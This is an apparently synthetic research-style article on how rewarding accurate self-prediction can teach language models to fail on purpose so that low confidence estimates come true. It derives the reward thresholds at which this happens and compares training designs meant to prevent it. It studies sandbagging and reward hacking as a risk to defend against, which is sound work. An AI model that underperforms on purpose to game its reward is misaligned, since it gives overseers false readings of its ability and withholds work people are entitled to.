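# Sandbagging to match low self-estimates: when rewarding accurate self-prediction teaches AI models to underperform

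## How a model comes to be rewarded for predicting its own performance

Language models can state how likely they are to succeed at a task. A developer may ask a model to solve a mathematics problem and give the probability that its answer is right, or to predict how many questions it will get right on a test. Several research groups now train models to make these self-estimates accurate by rewarding a model when its estimate agrees with the result. Because the model also produces the result, it can earn the reward either by predicting its performance better or by making its performance fit the prediction.

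Suppose a model gives itself a 30% chance of solving a problem and can decide how hard to try. The trainer penalizes it by the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the estimate is right and the model does its best, it has a 30% chance of a 0.49 penalty and a 70% chance of a 0.09 penalty, for an average of 0.21. If it instead submits an answer that is sure to be wrong, the penalty is 0.09 with the same estimate and zero with an estimate of 0%. The model can't guarantee a zero penalty by estimating 100%, because that doesn't enable it to solve a problem beyond its ability.

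This is matching underperformance, which means performing below one's ability so that a low self-estimate comes true. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study it in question answering. They call it confidence reward hacking, where a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low stated confidence is well calibrated. Abstention, which means giving no real answer (such as "Unknown"), has the same effect if the grader marks it as wrong. Whether failing on purpose increases the model's total reward depends on what else the trainer rewards, especially how much reward it gives for a right answer.

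### Why developers want self-estimates

Reasoning models are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is never penalized. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an honest "I don't know" gets the same as a confident error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions that require combining several paragraphs, then tested it on six other datasets. Its accuracy on those datasets barely changed (53.3% before training, 53.9% after), but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

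Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, and the model had an even chance of solving each task. The models chose more or less rationally given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted contracts they should have declined.

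A better self-estimate lets a cheap model pass hard work to an expensive one. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a mathematics problem or delegate it to a much larger model. Delegation raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.73 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.69 to 0.80 for one with 4 billion. Delegating the same number of problems at random gave only 0.65 and 0.72, so most of the gain came from choosing which problems to delegate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which act over many steps, using the estimate to help decide whether the agent should carry on, check its situation, or hand over to a human.

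Developers would also like to use self-estimates as evidence about what a model can do, because tests cover only a small part of the situations it may meet, and long tasks with many tools are expensive to build and hard to measure. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, include "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" among nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, and treat answering it accurately as a skill that training can improve. But Barkan and colleagues note that an agent that can foresee its failures is more dangerous when carrying out a cyberattack, because any failed action risks detection.

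### How training rewards a probability

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to higher scores more likely. If a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right, those two score 1 against a group average of 0.25, and the adjustment favours the reasoning that produced them. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, it reinforces a high-scoring response whether the model earned that score through foresight or by giving up.

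Developers want models to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match their actual success rates. A calibrated model succeeds at about 30 of every 100 tasks to which it gives a 30% chance of success. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that solves 40% of a test can be perfectly calibrated by giving 40% for every question, which requires no information about any particular question. A model that gives 0% for every question and answers none correctly is also perfectly calibrated.

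To reward calibration, trainers use a proper scoring rule, which scores probability estimates so that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that states an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, so trainers subtract the score from the reward. If the true success rate on a task is 30%, the model does best by stating 30%, which gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 10% or 50%.

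That guarantee holds only if the forecaster cannot change the outcome. This is a safe assumption for public events. *FutureWorld*, a training environment from 2026, rewards agents with the negative Brier score for predictions about the real world. The agent can search for information, but its searches do not affect whether the event takes place. The assumption fails for self-estimates, because a model can affect its own performance. The honest estimate of 30% still incurs an average penalty of 0.21 because the outcome is uncertain. The model can remove this penalty by changing the outcome, but not by reporting a different figure.

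### When the model gives its estimate

How easily a model can bring outcome and estimate together depends on when it gives the estimate and what the trainer compares it with.

In the most common arrangement, the model gives its estimate together with its answer. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, answer and then state its confidence in one response. The response earns a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one whatever the stated confidence, minus the Brier score. A right answer with a stated confidence of 80% therefore earns 0.96, a wrong answer at 80% earns −0.64, and a wrong answer at 0% earns 0. This reward is coupled, meaning that one number covers the whole response, so the accuracy of the estimate also shapes the reasoning and the answer. Damani and colleagues raise the worry that a model might learn to give answers certain to be wrong, and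 prove that their particular reward does not favour this. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds a Brier term to a correctness reward, partly for consistency with earlier methods, even though removing the term did little harm in its experiments and sometimes helped.

In a second arrangement, the model estimates its performance before attempting the task. Barkan and colleagues did this in their programming test. They set the reasoning budget to zero so that models that reason in a hidden scratchpad could not solve the whole task there before giving an estimate.

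If a trainer rewards estimates of this kind, whether the model can gain by failing on purpose depends on which attempt supplies the outcome. Yang and colleagues had the original model try each question five times and used the result as a fixed label throughout training. Zeng and colleagues mostly did the same. A model in training cannot change a label set before training, so failing on purpose brings it no reward. This design is a separated reward, because it rewards accurate estimates without also rewarding the model for changing its performance to match them.

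A model that predicts its success during an attempt can still affect the result. Hathidara's agent works through household tasks in a text-based simulation and states at every step how likely the episode is to end in success. The trainer scores each estimate against the final result. An agent that gives itself a 10% chance on its first move may have dozens of moves left, and it could raise its prediction score by failing deliberately. Hathidara also rewarded success in the same update, and the agent's success rate did not fall, so there was no visible sign that it did this.

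In the third arrangement, the model predicts its score on a whole test. On a single problem the outcome is either 1 or 0, so a stated 30% never matches exactly, and a model can get a perfect Brier score by failing only if it states 0%. On a test of 100 questions, a model that predicts a score of 30 can match it by answering 30 questions correctly and deliberately getting the rest wrong, provided it knows which 30 it can answer. A middling score also arouses less suspicion than a zero.

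*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, though its purpose was to measure self-knowledge, not reward it. Across nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given subject when a user pushed back. When the models had only a description to go on, their predictions barely tracked the measured rates (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did as well, at 0.28. The models had some idea of how AI systems behave in general but knew little about themselves in particular. The one evaluation that measured capability is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge, because the models mostly agreed on which subjects were hard, which left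 little specific to each model to know.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. The models were not underperforming to match a prediction, but the result makes it harder to assume that training a model to predict its behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged.

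### Why a low score may agree with a low estimate

Sandbagging here means strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whatever the motive, because a model that fails in order to make its own forecast come true may not be trying to hide anything. Many definitions include a motive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes models that intentionally underperform to obscure what they can do, often to avoid further oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* refers more loosely to models that "underperform during testing" and emphasizes the results, incorrect safety assessments and mistaken policy.

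Evaluators try to overcome underperformance of every kind through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation matters even when a model is not holding back, because a low score reflects how the model performed under particular conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites work by METR, another evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered more on some agentic tasks than differences between model versions.

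If a model gives itself a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and fails, the simplest explanation is that it did what it could and the problem was too hard. In that case, the low estimate was useful information.

The model may instead have learned a habit of failing, without any plan. Suppose it makes eight attempts at that problem under a reward that counts only the Brier score. Seven are honest tries with a stated confidence of 10%, each with an expected penalty of 0.09. The eighth happens to be the word "Unknown" with a stated confidence of 0%, which has no penalty. The eighth beats the group average, so training makes responses like it slightly more common, and after enough repetitions the model routinely gives up on hard problems. This can happen without the model having any concept of a test, a trainer or a reward. Tan and colleagues observed responses of exactly this form, and when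 they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for its estimates, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The failure may also be deliberate. The model could have solved the problem, or at least had a fair chance, but it chose a wrong answer because failing served some end, such as a good forecasting record or a reassuring test result. Only deliberate failure is sandbagging in the strict sense. Tan and colleagues write of models that "intentionally" answer wrongly, but the drop in accuracy they measured would look the same if training had only instilled a habit of answering wrongly.

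Calibration statistics cannot separate these explanations, since a 10% estimate followed by failure gets the same Brier score whatever the cause. Changing the conditions might separate them. Better tools or renewed training for correct answers might quickly undo a habit but do little for a model that is trying to fail. Developers first need to know whether a model lacks an ability or has it and does not show it, because a hidden ability may appear later, with other users or under another prompt. How far to trust a low estimate that comes true therefore depends on when a reward makes failing worthwhile and whether a better reward can remove the incentive.

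## When failing on purpose pays: the mathematics of the reward

A model that predicts its own success controls both its self-estimate, q, and the probability that its answer is right, p. Its ability, a, is the highest p it can reach by doing its best, and it can lower p to any value down to zero by deliberately doing worse.

The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

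The term (q − p)² measures the error in the estimate, and p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of the outcome. An honest report removes the error, but only a forecaster who controls the outcome can reduce the uncertainty.

If a trainer rewards only a good Brier score, a calibrated model with probability p of success expects a reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.09 when p is 10%, −0.25 at 50% and −0.16 at 80%. A model that predicts 0% and fails on purpose gets zero, which is better than honest effort at every p between 0 and 1. Even a model that would be right 99 times in 100 loses about 0.01 by trying. The gain from failing is largest at 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain, and small on nearly hopeless tasks.

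The same problem affects any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure symmetrically. Under such a rule, a calibrated forecaster's expected reward is lowest at p = 0.5 and equally high at p = 0 and p = 1. A model can nearly always guarantee failure but usually can't guarantee success. To remove the incentive to fail on purpose, the trainer has to make the rule favour success.

### Two thresholds for giving up

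The obvious way to tilt it is to add a correctness reward, λ, for every right answer. The expected reward becomes

λp − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Suppose the model plans its estimate and its attempt together. Whatever chance of success p it aims for, it will state q = p, so its expected reward is p² − (1 − λ)p. This is zero at p = 0, negative until p = 1 − λ, and positive after that. Because the curve bends upwards, its highest point between 0 and the model's ability a is at one of the ends. A planning model therefore either does its best or fails completely, and it fails when a is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, it gives up on every task where its best chance of success is under 80%, while λ = 0.9 lowers that threshold to 10%.

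Suppose the model has already committed to an estimate q when it decides how hard to try. A right answer earns λ − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so being right is worth λ − 1 + 2q more than being wrong. The model should therefore do its best if q is above (1 − λ)/2 and fail if q is below it. This threshold is half the planning model's, and it applies to the model's stated estimate, whatever its actual ability.

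With λ = 0.5 the planning threshold is 50% and the committed threshold is 25%. The expected rewards for two models that know their own ability are:

| Ability | State it and do one's best | State 0% and fail | State it, then fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.06 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0 | −0.64 |

The model with an ability of 80% should try whether it can plan ahead or has already given its honest estimate. The model with an ability of 30% should fail on purpose if it can plan ahead. But if it has already given its honest estimate, it should try, because failing would then reduce its reward by 0.09.

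A model that has committed to an estimate can also fail on tasks it is good at. If the model with an ability of 80% has stated 20%, it expects a reward of −0.12 from doing its best and −0.04 from failing on purpose, because its low estimate makes a success score worse than a failure.

Asking for the estimate before the attempt protects against a model that estimates honestly and is tempted to fail later, because the lower threshold then applies. It does not protect against a model that thinks ahead when it gives the estimate. Such a model will state 0%, and failing the attempt is then its best course too.

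### How large the correctness reward has to be

Both thresholds fall to zero when λ = 1, which is the reward Damani and colleagues use in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their Theorem 1 shows that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers with calibrated confidences, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The optimal policy is therefore to give that answer and state confidence in it honestly. In the notation above, a calibrated model's expected reward is p², which always rises with p.

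Their appendix covers a wider family of rewards, in which the trainer pays λ for a right answer and subtracts any proper scoring rule S. Here S(p,1) is the penalty on a right answer given with confidence p, and S(p,0) is the penalty on a wrong one. The reward favours the answer most likely to be right if and only if

S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ λ for every p.

The left-hand side is the extra penalty for being right after stating p. It is positive at low confidence, where success is unexpected, and the correctness reward λ must be at least as large. This is enough to ensure that a calibrated model's expected reward, W(p) = λp − pS(p,1) − (1 − p)S(p,0), never falls as p rises. A small increase in p also changes the model's estimate, but that change has no first-order effect because the estimate was already optimal under a proper scoring rule. The derivative is therefore W′(p) = λ − [S(p,1) − S(p,0)],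 which is never negative when the condition holds.

The printed proof has sign errors in its formulas for W and W′, but it reaches the correct condition. The main text states that condition with a strict inequality, which the Brier score with λ = 1 would fail at p = 0. The appendix gives the version the theorem needs.

For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With λ = 0.5, the condition fails when p is below 0.25, the same as the committed threshold.

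At λ = 1, the incentive to try is still very weak on hard problems. A model with a 10% chance of success gains 0.01 from an honest attempt, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone. A model that has already stated 0% gains nothing by being right, because the correctness reward and the penalty for the inaccurate prediction cancel. The theorem assumes that effort doesn't reduce the reward. If a trainer also penalizes long responses, and an honest attempt loses 0.01 more than giving up, a model gets more reward by giving up on any problem it has less than a 10% chance of solving. Raising λ to 1.2 lowers that threshold to about 4%.

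The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but no fixed λ removes the incentive to fail. If the model states confidence q, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The extra penalty for being right is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 at a confidence of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. With λ = 1, a committed model fails if it has stated less than about 27%, and a planning model fails if its ability is below about 65%. With λ = 5, these thresholds fall to about 0.7% and 1.8%.

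A trainer can remove the incentive to fail by setting a minimum estimate and a large enough correctness reward, λ. If the minimum is ε, the log penalty for a correct answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most ln((1 − ε)/ε), so with a minimum of 1%, any λ above 4.6 is enough. A maximum estimate isn't needed for this, but it caps the penalty for confident errors. Tan and colleagues tested a correctness reward of 1 with a log penalty weighted by 1/ln 202, about 0.19. Under this reward, a model that has committed to an estimate gains by failing only if the estimate is below 1/203, and the lowest estimate their models could give was 1/202. They found no sign of deliberate failure.

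### A general test for reward schemes

Damani and colleagues give the same reward for every right answer, while Tan and colleagues let the reward vary with confidence. Tan and colleagues define a reward scheme as a pair of functions, where f(q) is the reward for a right answer given with confidence q and g(q) is the reward for a wrong one. They want the scheme to have three properties.

- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence helps a model that is right and hurts one that is wrong.
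- **Proper scoring:** whatever the true probability p, the model expects the most by stating q = p.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest model, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), rises with p.

Interpretability adds no further restriction, because it provably follows from proper scoring. Best effort rules out underperforming to match a low self-estimate, and a mixing argument justifies it. Suppose a model with ability a would expect a higher reward if its ability were a lower value p. It can imitate the weaker model by stating p, trying its best with probability p/a and writing gibberish the rest of the time. Its overall chance of being right is then p, so its estimate is calibrated and it collects the higher expected reward.

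Under the Brier score with λ = 0.5, a model with an ability of 20% expects a reward of −0.06 from honest work, while an honest model with an ability of 10% expects −0.04. The more able model can also get −0.04 by stating 10% and spoiling half its answers. It does better still by stating 0% and spoiling all of them. Tan and colleagues point out that this failure may be hard to notice, because the incentive may exist only for some questions, and overall accuracy may rise during training while the model gives up on those.

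A trainer can easily check whether a proper scheme rewards best effort. Under such a scheme, the slope of the honest model's expected reward at p is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with p and g falls, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. The trainer therefore only has to check that a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. For the Brier score with a correctness reward, the two amounts are λ − 1 and 0, which again gives λ ≥ 1. For the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so the scheme fails the test.

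This is a looser requirement than boundedness, which Damani and colleagues use as a sufficient condition. The "Brier-log hybrid", one scheme that Tan and colleagues test, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores about −3.6, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. But at zero confidence both rewards are zero, so the scheme meets the requirement. An unlimited penalty creates an incentive to fail only if it applies to right answers given with low confidence.

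Tan and colleagues also show how to construct every scheme that passes. They start from a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Suppose a model enters many such quizzes with different values of t, and its stated confidence determines which ones it answers. Its average score across the quizzes is a reward scheme with the three properties, at least in their weaker forms, which allow ties. The RLCR reward is one of these averages, with more weight on quizzes that have a low t. In every quiz a wrong answer scores no more than abstaining, so a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. This remains true if right answers earn a fixed bonus, and every scheme that passes is one of these averages, with or without such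 a bonus.

Several of the reward schemes in Tan and colleagues' experiments fail the test, including Brier-2 and Log-1. Brier-2 gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts twice the Brier score, which is the λ = 0.5 example with every number doubled. Log-1 gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the log penalty. A planning model fails on purpose when its ability is below 0.5 under Brier-2 and below about 0.648 under Log-1, so Tan and colleagues conclude that Brier-2 is less prone to the problem. Their trained models fit this conclusion on some datasets, but on another, accuracy collapsed under both rewards. The committed thresholds, which follow from formulas in their appendix, are much closer together, at 0.25 and about 0.27, so a model that estimates its ability honestly before it has an incentive to fail would be at nearly the same risk under either reward.

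The distinction also matters to trainers who want a model to abstain when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues offer a way to modify a sound scheme so that it stops rewarding effort below a chosen confidence. If this change is applied to the RLCR reward with a chosen confidence of 25%, the committed threshold is 25%, but a model that plans ahead would give up on everything below 50%.

### Predicting a score on a whole test

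A model that predicts its score on a test can underperform without failing completely. Let ŝ be the predicted score and s the actual score, both as fractions of the maximum. The trainer gives a reward of v·s for the score and subtracts w(ŝ − s)² for prediction error.

Take a committed model that can choose its score freely up to its ability. Each small improvement in the score earns v per unit. Once the score is above the prediction, it also adds to the penalty at a rate of 2w(s − ŝ). These balance at

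s = ŝ + v/(2w).

With v = 0.2 and w = 1, the model stops at a score 0.1 above its prediction. If it could score 0.7 but predicted 0.4, it stops at 0.5 and earns 0.09, compared with 0.05 for scoring 0.7 and 0.08 for matching its prediction exactly.

This kind of underperformance requires a pessimistic estimate. If the same model had predicted 0.7, its target would be 0.8, which it can't reach, so it would do its best. A model that plans both numbers also has no reason to choose a low prediction, because it can set ŝ = s and receive v·s, which is highest at full effort. The low estimate must have another source, such as a mistake, a forecast made by an earlier and weaker version of the model, or some other reason for wanting a low score. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success on programming tasks. If that is typical, the incentive will seldom arise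 by accident, though training against overconfidence could overshoot and make estimates too low.

The planning model behaves differently here because it can match a predicted score exactly. In practice, test scores also vary by chance, which restores some of the incentive to fail on purpose. If a test has n independent questions, a planning model gains by deliberately failing any question where its chance of success is below 1 − nv/w. For n = 1, this is the earlier threshold, 1 − λ. With v = 0.2 and w = 1, the threshold reaches zero at five questions, so on longer tests chance variation gives the model no reason to fail on purpose.

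The committed model's incentive does not shrink in this way, and removing it takes a larger reward. On a single question, λ = 1 is enough whatever the model's estimate. When the model predicts a score, v = w is not always enough. For example, a model that could score 0.9 but predicted 0.2 stops at 0.7. The trainer needs v to be at least 2w to guarantee full effort after any prediction.

### Earlier work on forecasters who affect the outcome

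Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before anyone trained language models to state their confidence. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers prediction markets, where people earn money by forecasting events. A company that runs an internal market on whether a product release will succeed may give an employee a reason to sabotage the release. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, who pays for the forecasts. They characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property. The best-effort property is much the same requirement applied to self-estimates, where the developer is the principal, the model is the forecaster and a deliberately wrong answer is the sabotage.

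In the model of Shi and colleagues, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the incentive to sabotage. Comparing these costs requires a minimum standard for how strongly payments reward forecasting, since a flat fee gives nobody a reason to commit sabotage but also no reason to forecast well. Under their definition of that standard, as corrected in a published erratum, a rule provides incentive c if, for any fixed answer a forecaster might always give, there is some true probability at which reporting honestly would pay at least c more. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because the safest fixed answer, 50%, scores 0.25 worse than an honest report when the outcome is certain. Adding λ for a right answer doesn't change this figure. The extra cost matters less in training, where rewards are numbers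 and not money, though with a very large λ, calibration would account for only a small share of the differences in reward.

A second line of research studies forecasts that affect events because people hear them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, which its readers then help to cause. They treat a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is still accurate after it has had its effect. They show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring prediction is sometimes not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how predictions affect outcomes, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point.

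If raising a forecast by 10 percentage points raises the real probability by 2, the forecast that scores best under the Brier score can be wrong by up to 10 points. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make this error as small as desired, but these rules are impractical because they have to make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

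*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses a case similar to that of an AI model influenced by its own estimate. In Chan's "drift" model, the forecast pulls the real probability a fraction α of the way towards itself. No strictly proper scoring rule then makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, the best report is lower than the original probability when that probability is below 50%. With α = 0.2 and an original probability of 30%, the best report is about 23%, and the real probability falls to about 29%. Something similar could happen if a model works less carefully after writing down a low estimate, even without deciding to fail. The comparison doesn't hold above 50%, where Chan's forecaster raises the real probability by overstating it, because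 a model can't perform above its ability by predicting that it will.

Chan also considers using audits to penalize forecasters who misreport. Larger penalties bring the forecaster's best report closer to the truth, but under a proper scoring rule no finite penalty makes it exactly honest. A flat payment combined with the audit does, because the forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the penalty. Auditing a self-estimate would mean measuring the model's ability separately from the attempt that the estimate describes.

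Neither study of influential forecasts fully covers a model that underperforms to match its own forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish forecasts that change the world directly from the case, studied in earlier work, where forecasters act on the world after predicting. A model that fails on purpose belongs mainly to the second case. It also meets their standard of honesty, since a model that states 0% and then fails has made a perfectly accurate prediction. A developer who wants useful work therefore has to ask for effort as well as honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues also identify a remedy relevant to self-estimates, holding the outcome distribution fixed while the forecaster chooses its report, and labels measured before training have that effect.

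Making forecasters compete is less promising here. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between advisers removes their incentive to steer a decision-maker towards more predictable actions. But a model that predicts itself also controls the result, which gives it an advantage over any rival who expects honest effort. Suppose the rival correctly forecasts the model's ability at 80%, and the model's reward is the rival's Brier score minus the model's own. The model can expect a reward of zero if it states 80% and does its best, but it gets 0.64 if it states 0% and fails on purpose.

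### What the calculations assume

These results describe an agent that finds the policy with the highest expected reward, but training can reinforce only responses that the model produces. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model can answer a question 30% of the time. A right answer with a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.01, a wrong one earns −0.09, and "Unknown" with a confidence of 0% earns zero. If all three appear in a group of attempts, training may reinforce both the right answers and the refusals, depending on the group average. If no refusal appears, the model may never learn to give up, or it may get better at the question before it learns that failing earns more reward. But a model that has already stopped trying produces no right answers for training to reinforce, so it can keep failing questions that it could have learned to solve.

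The calculations also assume that the model can always fail on purpose. It can do so easily on an open question by answering with nonsense. On a yes-or-no question, a model that assigns its preferred answer a 60% chance of being right can only switch to the other answer, which has a 40% chance. Under the Brier score alone, switching gains nothing, because p(1 − p) is 0.24 in both cases. With four options, the model can pick the one to which it assigns the lowest probability, but that answer may still be correct. The model can guarantee failure on such tests only if the grader accepts blank or invalid answers and marks them wrong.

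Finally, the grader has to be correct. If it wrongly rejects one right answer in ten but always rejects "Unknown", honest effort earns less reward while giving up earns the same. With λ = 0.5, a planning model would then give up below an ability of about 56% instead of 50%. With λ = 1, it would still do its best, but its self-estimates would include the grader's mistakes, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. They also leave out partial credit. If a grader gives marks between 0 and 1 and the trainer penalizes the squared error in the predicted mark, the calculation for test scores applies, and a correctness reward of λ = 1 no longer guarantees full effort from a model that has underestimated itself.

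## Training designs that reward the estimate but not the matching performance

A coupled reward is safe only while the correctness reward outweighs what the model gains by failing. Trainers can also keep the calibration reward from influencing performance, so that its size matters less. They can do this by controlling which part of a response each reward affects, comparing the estimate with results recorded earlier, or having a separate predictor make the estimate.

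### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) score a model's answers separately from its confidence. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write eight responses to each problem, each with its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence scores higher the closer it is to a target, which is a mixture of whether that answer was right and what share of the eight answers were right.

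The trainer then compares each answer and each confidence separately with the group's average for its kind. If an answer beats the average, training makes its reasoning and answer tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) more likely. If a confidence beats the average, training makes only the confidence tokens more likely. This technique, called masking, stops each reward from affecting tokens outside its own part of the response.

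The response "Unknown" with a confidence of 0% scores well under a Brier score alone. Under DCPO, "Unknown" scores 0 as an answer, which is never above the group average, so the update never favours it. The 0% confidence still scores well, but this only teaches the model to accurately state 0% after it has written "Unknown".

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on math problems. They compared DCPO with RLCR, the coupled reward of Damani and colleagues, and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that here rewarded only correct answers. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems.

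| Training | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When the GRPO model did not have to state a confidence, it solved 42.5% of the AIME problems and averaged 60.4%, so DCPO was about as accurate as training for accuracy alone. RLCR and DCPO differed by fewer than three problems on AIME, and both solved 90.2% of the easier MATH-500 test. Programming results were similar. On one set of recent coding problems, GRPO solved 32.0%, DCPO 31.4% and RLCR 26.7%.

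The best evidence for masking comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues removed only that part of the method. Average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

DCPO's confidence score is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from the target rather than the squared distance. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the target is the average of the answer's own correctness (0% or 100%) and the group's accuracy. The target is then 65% after a right answer and 15% after a wrong one. Wrong answers are more common, so the model scores best by always stating 15%. With masking, this flaw distorts only the estimate, but under a coupled reward it could also affect how hard the model tries.

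### Why the coupled reward lost accuracy

RLCR's lower accuracy on AIME doesn't seem to come from the model underperforming to match its own estimates, because the correctness reward is large enough that failing on purpose wouldn't increase the total reward. The RLCR model also did better than the untrained model on all five tests. It seems to have learned less than it could have, which ordinary interference between the two rewards could explain.

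A model might answer a hard problem eight times, with one right answer at 20% confidence, four wrong answers at 10%, and three wrong answers at 80%. RLCR gives these responses rewards of 0.36, −0.01 and −0.64 respectively, for a group average of −0.20. The four wrong responses with low confidence score above that average, so training reinforces everything in them, including the faulty reasoning. DCPO would reinforce only their confidence and would count their reasoning as below average.

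A second effect, stronger on hard problems, is that RLCR rewards a right answer less when the model states low confidence. A right answer earns 1.6 more than a wrong one at 80% confidence, but only 0.2 more at 10% and nothing extra at 0%. If a model states 0% in all eight responses and gets one right, all eight earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the right one. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards the extremes, which makes these all-0% groups more likely. This would also explain why RLCR fell behind GRPO only on the two AIME tests, the hardest of the five, and was slightly ahead on the other three when both models stated a confidence.

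Ma and colleagues have a more general explanation, which they call a gradient conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Making right answers more frequent then raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it, so the two updates conflict. However, they treat accuracy as fixed when they work out how to improve calibration. If accuracy can change too, and calibration error is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the conflict disappears, because more right answers raise accuracy at least as fast as average confidence. Because they hold accuracy fixed, their argument also can't describe a model that lowers its accuracy to fit its confidence.

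This evidence doesn't rule out that the RLCR model gave up on some problems. Examining its wrong answers on AIME would help show whether it did. Interference should produce serious attempts that contain mistakes, while deliberate failure should produce blanks, nonsense or the "Unknown" responses that Tan and colleagues found under other rewards.

### What to mask when the estimate comes first

In DCPO, the model states its confidence after its answer, so the stated confidence can't change the answer. If the model gives its estimate before the attempt, the same masks are not enough, because the estimate is in the model's context while it works.

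Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time after stating 30%, but only 10% of the time after stating 0%, perhaps because a response that opens by predicting failure tends to continue with a low-effort attempt. The expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.10 for stating 0%. The calibration reward applies only to the estimate, but it still favours 0% because stating 0% makes failure more likely, even if the model doesn't plan to fail.

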